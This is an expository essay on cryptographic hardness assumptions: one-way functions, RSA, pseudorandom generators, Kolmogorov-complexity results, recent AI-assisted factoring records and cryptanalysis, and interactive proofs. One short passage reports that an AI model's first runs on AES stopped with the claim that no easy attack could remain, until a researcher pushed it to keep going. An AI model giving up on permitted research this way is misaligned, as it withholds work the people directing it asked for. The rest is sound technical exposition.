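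Fortnow points out that cryptographers choose their problem and design it to be hard, whereas other problems come from applications or nature. Breaking a code can be written as a 3-SAT formula, often one no larger than the industrial formulas that solvers handle, so the solvers' success must depend on where the formulas come from. In *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025), he suggested that machine learning works by finding structure that allows data to be compressed, while encrypted data looks random and has no structure it can find. He called this only the beginnings of a theory. A reader replied that average-case hardness might already be the right formalisation, since Ajtai's reduction establishes it for some codes if the underlying lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

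The codes may also prove less secure than Optiland requires. In July 2026, after AI helped break a proposed signature scheme, the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing because the world is only now choosing new public-key standards (quoted in Willison 2026). But he made an exception for the possibility that we live in Minicrypt, where every replacement would eventually fail too.

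## One-way functions: hard puzzles made together with their solutions

Cryptographers need to produce hard problems together with their solutions, because a code that locks out its rightful users is useless. Professor Grouse cannot do this in Pessiland, where he can pose hard problems but cannot answer them himself. A one-way function f makes it possible. The maker picks a random x, computes y = f(x) and publishes y. The problem is to find an input that f maps to y, and the maker already knows that x is one.

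### The definition

A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every efficient randomised algorithm A,

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] is negligible when x is a random string of n bits.

"Negligible" means that the probability eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. The probability covers both the choice of x and A's own random choices. A succeeds if it finds any input that gives the same output as x. If A had to recover x itself, a function that maps everything to 0 would qualify as one-way, since nobody could tell which x had gone in. A is also given n because, without it, a function that outputs only the length of x would seem hard to invert. Its output is so short that A would run out of time before writing down a long enough answer.

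Anyone can check a proposed solution by computing f once, so inverting f is an NP search problem. If P = NP, a solver can build up a solution one bit at a time, and no function is one-way. The existence of one-way functions therefore implies P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case, while a one-way function requires A to fail on nearly every x. P ≠ NP also wouldn't give anyone a way to make hard instances with known solutions.

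Planting a solution without giving it away can be hard. Suppose someone picks a secret assignment and writes down random three-literal clauses, throwing out any that the assignment fails to satisfy. There are eight ways to negate the variables in a clause, and the assignment satisfies all but one. In those seven, each variable's literal is true four times and false three times. If a variable occurs in 1,000 clauses, about 571 of its literals agree with the secret assignment and 429 disagree, so counting how often the variable appears with and without negation reveals its value.

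*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) credits Impagliazzo with observing that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficient program generates hard instances of an NP problem along with their solutions. Given a one-way function f, the program can pick a random x and output f(x) as the instance and x as the solution. Conversely, given such a program, let g map its random choices to the instance it produces, leaving out the solution. Then g is one-way, because anyone who could invert it could find random choices that produce the same instance and rerun the program on them to get a solution.

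### Multiplication and factoring

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* gives the example of the primes 6,547 and 7,079. Multiplying them by hand takes a few minutes and gives 46,346,213. Someone who has only the product and tries to divide it by 2, 3, 4 and so on finds a factor on the 6,546th attempt. For two 200-digit primes, schoolbook multiplication takes about 40,000 single-digit multiplications, while trial division is infeasible.

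There are much faster ways to factor than trial division, but no published method for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time. In November 2026, an AI system at Google improved the best proven bound by finding an algorithm in the class L[1/3] (Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*). The exponent of its running time grows roughly as the cube root of the number of digits.

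The difficulty of factoring a product depends on the numbers multiplied. About one in 460 random 200-digit numbers is prime, so two chosen at random are both prime about once in 210,000 tries. Other products often have small factors, which make them easier to factor. Multiplication of arbitrary numbers may therefore be only weakly one-way, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails to invert it on at least a 1/q(n) share of inputs of length n, for some fixed polynomial q.

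Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how to turn a weak one-way function into a strong one, by applying f to many random inputs and publishing all the outputs. An attacker who fails on 1% of single puzzles, and treats each one separately, solves 2,000 of them with a probability of about 2 in a billion. The proof must also cover attackers who work on all the puzzles at once. If such an attacker succeeded, someone who wanted to solve one given puzzle could put it at a random place in a list, fill the other places with puzzles of their own making, and give the attacker the list. Weak and strong one-way functions are therefore "existentially equivalent", in the words of *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026). For factoring, a simpler remedy is to test random numbers until two of them are prime.

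Modular exponentiation is another candidate. It maps x to the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by a prime p, and inverting it means finding a discrete logarithm. With p = 13 and x = 11, repeated squaring gives the remainders 2, 4, 3 and 9 for the exponents 1, 2, 4 and 8. Since 11 = 8 + 2 + 1, 2¹¹ has the same remainder as 9 × 4 × 2 = 72, namely 7. A 400-digit exponent takes only about 1,300 squarings. This function doesn't need Yao's construction, because discrete logarithms are random self-reducible.

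### Trapdoors and a toy version of RSA

Someone who computes f(x) knows the solution to that one puzzle, but can't necessarily solve puzzles that other people make with the same f. A trapdoor one-way function comes with a secret that allows its holder to invert f on any output. The best-known candidate is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in the late 1970s. Here is a version with tiny numbers:

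1. The receiver picks two secret primes, 13 and 17, and publishes their product, 221, and an exponent, 5.
2. To send the number 7, the sender computes 7⁵ = 16,807, divides by 221 and sends the remainder, 11.
3. The receiver computes 11²⁹ and divides by 221. The remainder is 7.

The secret exponent 29 recovers m because remainders of powers repeat. If 13 does not divide m, then m¹² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13. Likewise, if 17 does not divide m, then m¹⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17. Since 48 is a multiple of both 12 and 16, m⁴⁸ leaves remainder 1 when divided by either prime. Raising m to the 5th power and then to the 29th gives m¹⁴⁵, and 145 is 3 × 48 + 1, so the result leaves the same remainder as m. (This also holds when 13 or 17 divides m.) Euclid's algorithm quickly finds 29 from 5 and 48, but the 48 comes from the secret primes.

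Anyone who can factor the public number can therefore read the messages. Anyone who can undo squaring can also factor the number, but nobody knows whether the same is true of the 5th power, since there might be a way to undo it without factoring.

The toy scheme would be insecure even with enormous primes. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that the message is either 7 for "yes" or 8 for "no". They can encrypt both with the public key and see which result matches, so the ease of checking breaks the code. Goldreich's article in XRDS sets a stricter standard, under which an adversary must not be able to compute anything from the encrypted messages that could not be computed efficiently without them. Practical versions of RSA mix random bits into each message to prevent such guessing.

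### Hard-core bits

One-wayness prevents an attacker from recovering a whole input, but it may not hide every part of it. Modular exponentiation, for example, reveals whether the exponent x is even. With p = 13, 2⁶ leaves remainder 12, which is equivalent to −1 modulo 13. The 6th power of 2ˣ therefore leaves remainder 1 if x is even and 12 if x is odd. Someone who sees only the output 7 can compute that 7⁶ leaves remainder 12 and conclude that x is odd.

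A hard-core bit is a bit about x that nobody can efficiently guess from f(x) with a probability noticeably above 1/2. In 1989 Goldreich and Levin showed how to get one from any one-way function. They pick a second random string r, as long as x, and publish it along with f(x). The hard-core bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For x = 1011 and r = 0110, positions 2 and 3 of x contain 0 and 1, so the bit is 1.

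The proof shows how to use a program that predicts this bit to find x. If the program were always right, running it with r set to 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 would give x bit by bit. If it were right for more than three quarters of all r, one could run it on a random r and then on the same r with the ith bit flipped. Both predictions would be right more than half the time, and when both are right, they differ exactly when the ith bit of x is 1. A majority vote over many choices of r then gives the correct bit.

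This method fails if the program is right only 51% of the time, because the two predictions are wrong too often for their combination to be useful. Goldreich and Levin found a way to need only one of the two from the program, the prediction with the ith bit flipped. We choose 20 random strings and guess their 20 hard-core bits. The strings can be combined in about a million ways, and the guesses determine the bit for every combination, which replaces the other prediction. There are also about a million possible sets of guesses, each of which gives a candidate for x. One set is right, so we can find an x that works by computing f on every candidate. With enough strings, this succeeds for any advantage over random guessing that is not negligible.

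### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a fast, deterministic program G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. It is secure if every efficient test accepts G's output and a truly random string of the same length with probabilities that differ only negligibly.

Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali built a pseudorandom generator from modular exponentiation in the early 1980s. The program starts from a seed x and repeatedly replaces x with the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by a prime p. For each number, including the seed, it outputs 1 if the number is in the lower half of the range from 1 to p − 1 and 0 if not. This output is a hard-core bit if discrete logarithms are hard to find. With p = 13 and the seed 5, the numbers are 5, 6, 12, 1, 2, 4, 3, 8 and 9, and the output is 110111100. The sequence then repeats, but with a suitable prime of several hundred digits, a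 repetition is extremely unlikely in practice.

To see why no test can detect such output, suppose a test accepts 1,000-bit outputs 10 percentage points more often than random strings. If we replace the output's bits with coin flips one at a time, the acceptance rate must fall by 10 points over the 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.01 points or more. We could then use the test to guess the bit at that position slightly better than chance, which is impossible because the bit is hard-core.

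Pseudorandom strings are easier to produce than to recognize, which reverses the usual asymmetry. Consider a generator that turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. The seed is a certificate that a string came from this generator, since anyone who has it can run the generator once and compare. Someone with only the string can count the 1s, look for patterns or try to compress it, but if the generator is secure, every feasible test gives the same results as it would for coin flips. Yet at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings are outputs, so a truly random string almost certainly has no seed. A fast computation can therefore give an object a property that no efficient test of the object alone can detect.

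The opposite claim, that a string has no seed, may also be hard to certify. Steven Rudich conjectured in 1997 that some generators withstand even tests that receive a certificate. For these generators, no system of short certificates could rule out a seed for any sizeable share of random strings.

A secure generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function. If someone could find seeds from outputs, they could test whether a string came from the generator by looking for a seed and running the generator on it to check. The test would succeed often enough on real outputs but almost never on random strings, so the generator would not be secure.

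The other direction, building a generator from any one-way function, is much harder. Modular exponentiation maps each input in its range to a different output, so its outputs are as random as its inputs. Other functions can send many inputs to one output. If every output of f has exactly 2ᵏ inputs, then f(x) contains n − k bits of randomness, and the other k bits are in the choice among those inputs. Random hash functions can extract almost all of both amounts, and a few hard-core bits more than make up for the loss. But in general, the number of inputs varies between outputs and may be hard to calculate. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby solved this problem in work first published in 1989 and published in full in 1999. Their result means generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a simpler construction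 by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

### Encryption and signatures

Two people who share a secret seed can use a generator to send each other encrypted messages. To encrypt 101100110, the sender lines it up with the toy output 110111100 and flips each message bit that is above a 1, which gives 011011010. The receiver flips the same bits back. Without the seed, the encrypted message is indistinguishable from random bits. The two must never use the same stretch of output twice, because comparing the two encrypted messages would show where the originals differ. Private-key encryption of this kind, for messages longer than the key, is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. Public-key encryption seems to require a stronger assumption, such as that trapdoors exist.

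Digital signatures do not need a trapdoor. In a method Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, a signer who will later sign either 0 or 1 picks two secret inputs and publishes f of each. If f(x) is the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 13, the secrets might be 5 for 0 and 9 for 1, and the published values are then 6 and 5. To sign 1, the signer reveals 9, and anyone can check that 2⁹ leaves remainder 5. To forge a signature on 0, an attacker would have to find a number that f maps to 6.

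Signing a 256-bit message takes 512 secrets. Each set can safely sign only one message, because signing a second would reveal both secrets for every bit where the two messages differ. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a scheme that signs many messages with a single public key.

Signatures have weaker soundness than certificates for NP problems. An unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignment, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot supply one. But a valid signature exists for every message, including those the signer never approved. The verifier would accept such a signature, so the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can forge one.

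### A single problem behind all one-way functions

Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave the question open, and breaking one candidate would not by itself break the others. Aaronson expects algorithms discovered by AI to break some systems now in use.

Levin showed in 1985 how to construct a function that is one-way if any function is. It reads about the first log n bits of its n-bit input as a program and runs that program on the rest for a limited time. If a one-way function exists, a random input begins with a program for it with probability about 1/n, which makes Levin's function weakly one-way. Yao's method then converts it into a strongly one-way function. Like universal search, this construction works by including every program, so it doesn't help determine whether one-way functions exist.

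Liu and Pass found a more natural problem with the same property, based on time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. They proved that, for any polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0, one-way functions exist exactly when Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings.

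Getting close to the right value is easy because almost no string can be compressed much. Fewer than one in a million 1,024-bit strings have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string, so an algorithm that always answers "1,024" is rarely off by more than about 20 bits. But Liu and Pass showed that an efficient algorithm with even a slightly better success rate than this one could be used to invert every candidate one-way function.

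If Kᵗ is hard, the following function is one-way. It takes a length ℓ and a random string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints. Because the program is chosen before the string it prints, each instance comes with a solution. Inverting the function means finding a program of length ℓ that prints the given string. Someone who could almost always do this could compute Kᵗ(z) for most strings z by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion succeeded. Random programs print some strings more often than others, so an inverter might fail mainly on the rarer ones. But every string has a program not much longer than itself, so it appears at least about 1/n times as often as it would if all strings were equally likely, ignoring constant factors. An inverter that fails rarely enough on the function's outputs therefore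 also works for most strings.

The other direction starts with a one-way function and uses it to build a pseudorandom generator. The generator's outputs have short programs, consisting of its code and the seed, while most random strings have none. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ correctly for every string would therefore break the generator. An algorithm that is occasionally wrong might not, because generator outputs are normally so rare that it could be wrong about all of them. Liu and Pass solved this problem with a generator that adds only on the order of log n bits and preserves nearly all the randomness of its seed. Its outputs are spread over too many strings for the algorithm's rare errors to cover.

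Their function is too complicated for practical use, according to Quanta Magazine, but the theorem prompted much further research. In *Hardness on Any Samplable Distribution Suffices* (2021), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam proved that one-way functions exist exactly when Kolmogorov complexity without a time limit is hard to approximate on strings from some samplable distribution.

Later work replaced average-case hardness with worst-case hardness. Liu and Pass (2023), in *On One-way Functions and the Worst-case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, considered the task of distinguishing strings with short, fast programs from strings that fast programs can barely compress. They restricted it to strings for which a time limit makes little difference to the length of the shortest program. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm fails on some of these strings. Nobody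 has shown that the restricted task is NP-hard, so this result does not derive cryptography from P ≠ NP, a goal Liu and Pass described as "still wide open".

Hirahara (2023), in *Capturing One-Way Functions via NP-Hardness of Meta-Complexity*, came closer to connecting one-way functions with NP. He defined a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which the program receives a random sample from a given distribution as a hint. One-way functions exist exactly when NP is hard in the worst case and approximating this quantity is NP-hard under randomised reductions. A proof that the approximation is NP-hard would therefore show that one-way functions exist if NP is hard in the worst case.

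Quantum computers might allow some cryptography even without one-way functions. In a one-way puzzle, a quantum computer efficiently produces a puzzle and its solution together, but no efficient quantum algorithm can find a solution from the puzzle alone. Unlike with a one-way function, there may be no fast way to check a solution. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) connects the existence of such puzzles to the average-case hardness of a quantum version of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity.

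## How cryptographic hardness assumptions have held up

Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, so cryptographers trust a candidate mainly because capable people have tried to invert it and failed. For about half a century, attempts to break their codes have tested the belief that some searches stay hard. Attackers have strong reasons to succeed, and anyone can quickly check a successful attack if the attacker reveals it.

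### The factoring record

In 1977, the inventors of RSA set a challenge with a 129-digit number. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored the number in 1994, after about eight months of work. Faster computers explain only part of the difference, because factoring algorithms had also improved greatly.

The better algorithms look for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. To factor 1,207, we can square numbers just above its square root and keep the squares whose remainders have only small prime factors. 35² leaves 18 = 2 × 3², and 37² leaves 162 = 2 × 3⁴. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 54². Since 35 × 37 leaves 88, the squares of 88 and 54 leave the same remainder, and 88 − 54 = 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,207.

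The number field sieve, the fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, is a more elaborate version of this. Its sieving stage collects billions of relations like the two above. A linear algebra stage then finds which ones to multiply so that every prime occurs an even number of times in the product. The running time is roughly exp(1.923·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps, or about 2^82 for an 896-bit number, while trial division could take 2^448.

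In 1991 RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. A team factored RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits, in February 2020. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), this took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Thomé, a member of the team, expected the 260-digit RSA-260 to need roughly three times as much computation (quoted in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

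Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. He used the number field sieve and moved the heavy work to graphics processors (GPUs), with help from Cognition's Devin coding agents. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and the final matrix had 656 million rows. Lu estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than with the best methods publicly known before.

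Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. He ran it on idle machines, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The table draws on *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records.

| Number | Bits | Factored | Work |
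|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | not listed |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | no | about 30 times RSA-896 |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | no | about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times RSA-896 |

Checking these results takes one multiplication. On the page *RSA-896* (2026), Weis gives both 135-digit factors, which end in 919 and 489. Those endings multiply to 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can confirm the other digits in a fraction of a second. When someone claimed in 2023 to have broken 2048-bit RSA, Munch-Andersen replied in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA* (2023) that anyone with a much better method would have proved it by including the factors of a challenge number.

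RSA keys in current use normally have at least 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit key with the methods of 2026 would take about a trillion GPU-years. At the prices Lu used, that would cost around 30 quadrillion dollars, a few hundred times the world's annual economic output. This estimate is only an extrapolation from the formula and leaves out practical obstacles such as moving data around an enormous matrix. *New RSA number factored* also estimates that the task would take roughly 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

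Older 1,024-bit keys are much less safe. At the same prices, factoring one would cost about $28 million, and in November AI agents at Google DeepMind found two ways to make attacks on such keys cheaper (Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Nadia Heninger, who worked on RSA-250, told SciTechDaily that cryptographers need regular records like these to update their recommended key sizes.

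Later that month, Google proved that factoring is in L[1/3], but the proof did not change those recommendations. The best proven bound had been L[1/2] since 1992, as Faisal notes, but engineers had long assumed that the number field sieve was faster. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that the new work proves the sieve's running time without unproven assumptions but does not make the sieve faster (BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026)).

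All of these estimates are for ordinary computers. Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers in 1994, and the obstacle since then has been building a large enough machine. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take a million error-prone qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) running for a week, a twentieth of the number of qubits in Google's 2019 estimate.

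### HAWK and seven-round AES

To prepare for quantum computers, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is choosing post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum ones. NIST publishes the candidates so that outsiders can attack them before anyone relies on them. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when AI found a serious weakness in it.

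According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack on HAWK. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker but had not shown whether an attacker could find one. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

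The attack still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and larger keys would remove much of it.

Anthropic published a second result at the same time, on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for people who share a secret key. The 128-bit version of AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, again for about $100,000. The attack does not work on all ten rounds, and even on seven it remains impractical. The attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take over a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

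These results took very different amounts of work to check. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on the small version, so a sceptic can generate a key and see whether the code recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, which exists only as an argument about how many steps it would take. Mythos found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Specialists might have been quicker.

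A recovered key is a certificate for one instance, like a satisfying assignment. The claim that a method would recover any key in a given number of steps needs a mathematical proof as its certificate. Checking a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose can take longer than finding the idea behind it. A computer could check each step of a version written in Lean, but experts would still have to confirm that the formal statement describes the real cipher.

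### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published papers about the lattice problems behind two post-quantum standards that NIST has adopted, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Ajtai's random lattice problem, described earlier, uses columns chosen independently, whereas the standards generate many columns from one. For example, the column (3, 5, 1, 6) yields (−6, 3, 5, 1), then (−1, −6, 3, 5), then (−5, −1, −6, 3). Each step moves every entry one place to the right, and the last entry wraps round to the front with its sign changed. The real columns have 256 entries. This structure makes keys much smaller, but it could give attackers a pattern to exploit.

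One paper describes a quantum algorithm that would, for large enough keys, solve the standards' underlying problem faster than any earlier method. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than known attacks, which are already far too slow to be a threat (Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, calculated that the algorithm would need at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations. By comparison, guessing a 256-bit secret takes at most about 10⁷⁷ attempts. As with the 3-SAT algorithms of October, the better growth rate helps only when instances are extremely large.

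The result still matters because researchers often improve an algorithm once they know it exists, and the review group thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements. Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards, though it still counts them among the strongest available. Three more papers in the release increased confidence in lattices without the repeating structure. Schemes built on these lattices are slower but possibly safer.

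### Weaknesses that remain unpublished

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its release, the NSA explained that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026), and a separate joint statement also ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

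Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic systems that internet security depends on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics of the systems, not in the software that runs them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

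Outsiders cannot judge from the statement how serious the weaknesses are, but it does show that some people can know more than has been published. The estimates for RSA-2048 therefore describe the resources needed for the best published attack, and a better-informed attacker might need fewer, whether or not RSA is among the affected systems.

### How much survival is worth

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say that cryptographers normally come to trust a system after it survives repeated attempts to break it. How much trust it earns depends on who has tried and how. People with limited time had reviewed HAWK for two years before 60 hours of machine work broke it by combining known ideas more thoroughly. The unpublished weaknesses had also been there all along, and earlier searchers had either missed them or kept them secret.

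AES, a standard since 2001, has done better. The new kind of attacker gained only a constant factor against a weakened version. That is modest evidence for the cipher's security, since a much stronger attack might still exist. The first runs with Mythos on AES ended with messages that the cipher was too well studied for any easy attack to remain, and a researcher had to push the model to look for new ideas. If human experts avoid famous targets for the same reason, some targets that have long gone unbroken have faced fewer serious attempts than their age suggests.

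Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years proved wrong within two decades, but the broader claim that no fast factoring algorithm is publicly known for ordinary computers has remained true for almost fifty years. Engineers can respond to a wrong estimate by using longer keys, as they did with RSA, but a polynomial-time attack with a reasonable exponent would leave no practical key size that was secure.

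### How far a failure spreads

A successful attack reduces the computation needed to find a solution to one problem, while checking a solution takes as much as before. After the attack on HAWK, finding was still much harder than checking. For SIKE, another candidate in NIST's programme, the gap nearly vanished in 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key in about an hour. Their attack used extra information that SIKE's users had to publish, and it did not solve the more general problem the scheme was based on.

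The early public-key system that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built in 1978 shows why a complete break can leave a related problem hard. It is based on subset sum, the NP-complete problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. Suppose the receiver's secret list is 2, 3, 7, 14, in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it. The receiver multiplies each number by 10 and takes the remainder after division by 31, which gives the public list 20, 30, 8, 16. To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 44. The receiver multiplies 44 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and again takes the remainder after division by 31, which is 23. The receiver then repeatedly subtracts the largest secret number that fits and finds that 23 is 14 + 7 + 2. These are the fourth, third and first secret numbers, so the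 bits are 1011.

In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method for turning such public lists back into easy ones. The method relies on the lists being disguised easy ones, so it does not solve subset sum in general. Trapdoors need some special structure, and an attack on that structure may not work on instances without it.

The assumption that a problem is hard fails if the problem reduces to another that turns out to be easy. An efficient way to invert Levin's universal function would break every one-way function, and a polynomial-time algorithm for subset sum would make P equal NP. Factoring is unlikely to be NP-complete, because NP would then equal coNP. A fast factoring algorithm would therefore break RSA but, as far as anyone knows, would not give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

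ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on structured lattices, so a practical attack on those lattices could break both. NIST has chosen HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because it relies instead on the difficulty of correcting random errors in coded messages.

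## What a weak checker can verify by asking questions

An NP certificate is a single message from the prover to the verifier. In the mid-1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, studied what a verifier can do if it can also toss coins and ask the prover questions. Such a verifier can check claims that seem to have no short certificates, including the claim that a formula has no solution. Most of these protocols don't rely on a hardness assumption, so they work even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

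### Telling two networks apart

Two networks are isomorphic if they are the same apart from their labels. A list matching the labels of one to the labels of the other certifies that they are isomorphic, but nobody has found a short certificate for every pair that is not. Babai's 2015 algorithm for deciding whether two networks are isomorphic is slower than polynomial, and Fortnow's list of the theory results that OpenAI released in October 2026 does not include a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem.

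Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check that two networks differ. For example, a chain of four dots differs from a star, in which one dot is joined to the other three, although both have four dots and three lines.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks.
2. It gives the dots random new labels and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the network it came from.

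In this case the prover can look for a dot with three lines. Whenever the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power is always right. If they are isomorphic, shuffling either one produces each possible labelling with the same probability, so the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin and any answer is right half the time. Twenty right answers in a row would then have a chance of less than one in a million. The verifier already knows the answer to each question, so its only evidence that the networks differ is that the prover knows it too.

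An interactive proof for a decision problem is a protocol of this kind with a randomised polynomial-time verifier. If the claim is true, the honest prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. If the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3. Repeating the protocol makes both error probabilities as small as desired.

The verifier needs randomness, because without it a prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. That record would be an ordinary certificate, so the problem would be in NP. Keeping the coin tosses secret matters less, because they can be made public by adding two rounds, as Wu writes in *The sum-check protocol*. A constant number of rounds is probably not enough to check every coNP claim, because if it were, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lower levels.

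### The sum-check protocol

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a protocol that lets a prover convince a verifier of how many solutions a formula has, using one round per variable. If the number is zero, the formula is unsatisfiable.

The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not b" becomes 1 − b, "y and z" becomes yz, and "y or z" becomes y + z − yz. The formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) turns into

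f(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(1 − b + bc).

This is 1 for every solution and 0 for every other assignment, so the sum of f over all eight assignments is the number of solutions, which is 4. To check the claim without adding up eight terms, the two parties work with remainders after division by 13:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 4 and sends 2a + 1, the sum of f over b and c with a left open. At a = 0 and a = 1 this is 1 and 3, which add up to 4 as they should. The verifier picks a random value, say a = 5, where 2a + 1 is 11.
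2. The prover sends 4b² + 10, the sum over c when a = 5. At b = 0 and b = 1 this is 10 and 1, which add up to 11. The verifier picks b = 3, where the value is 7.
3. The prover sends 5c + 1, which is f when a = 5 and b = 3. At c = 0 and c = 1 this is 1 and 6, which add up to 7. The verifier picks c = 2, where the value is 11.
4. The verifier computes f(5, 3, 2) from the formula. The two factors are 6 and 4, and 24 leaves remainder 11, so the verifier accepts.

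The values 5, 3 and 2 do not mean true or false, but the polynomial is defined there all the same. Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the formula has five solutions. Each polynomial it sends must have the right values at 0 and 1, so it has to keep lying:

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | Verifier picks | Prover's value there | True value there |
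|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a + 1 | 3a + 1 | 5 | a = 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 4b² + 10 | 4b² + 5b + 10 | 3 | b = 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 5c + 1 | 7c + 1 | 9 | c = 2 | 2 | 11 |

Each sum matches the prover's previous claim, so the false claim passes all three rounds. The verifier then computes f(5, 3, 2) = 11, compares it with 2, and rejects. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) uses a similar two-variable example to show that the verifier cannot skip this last step.

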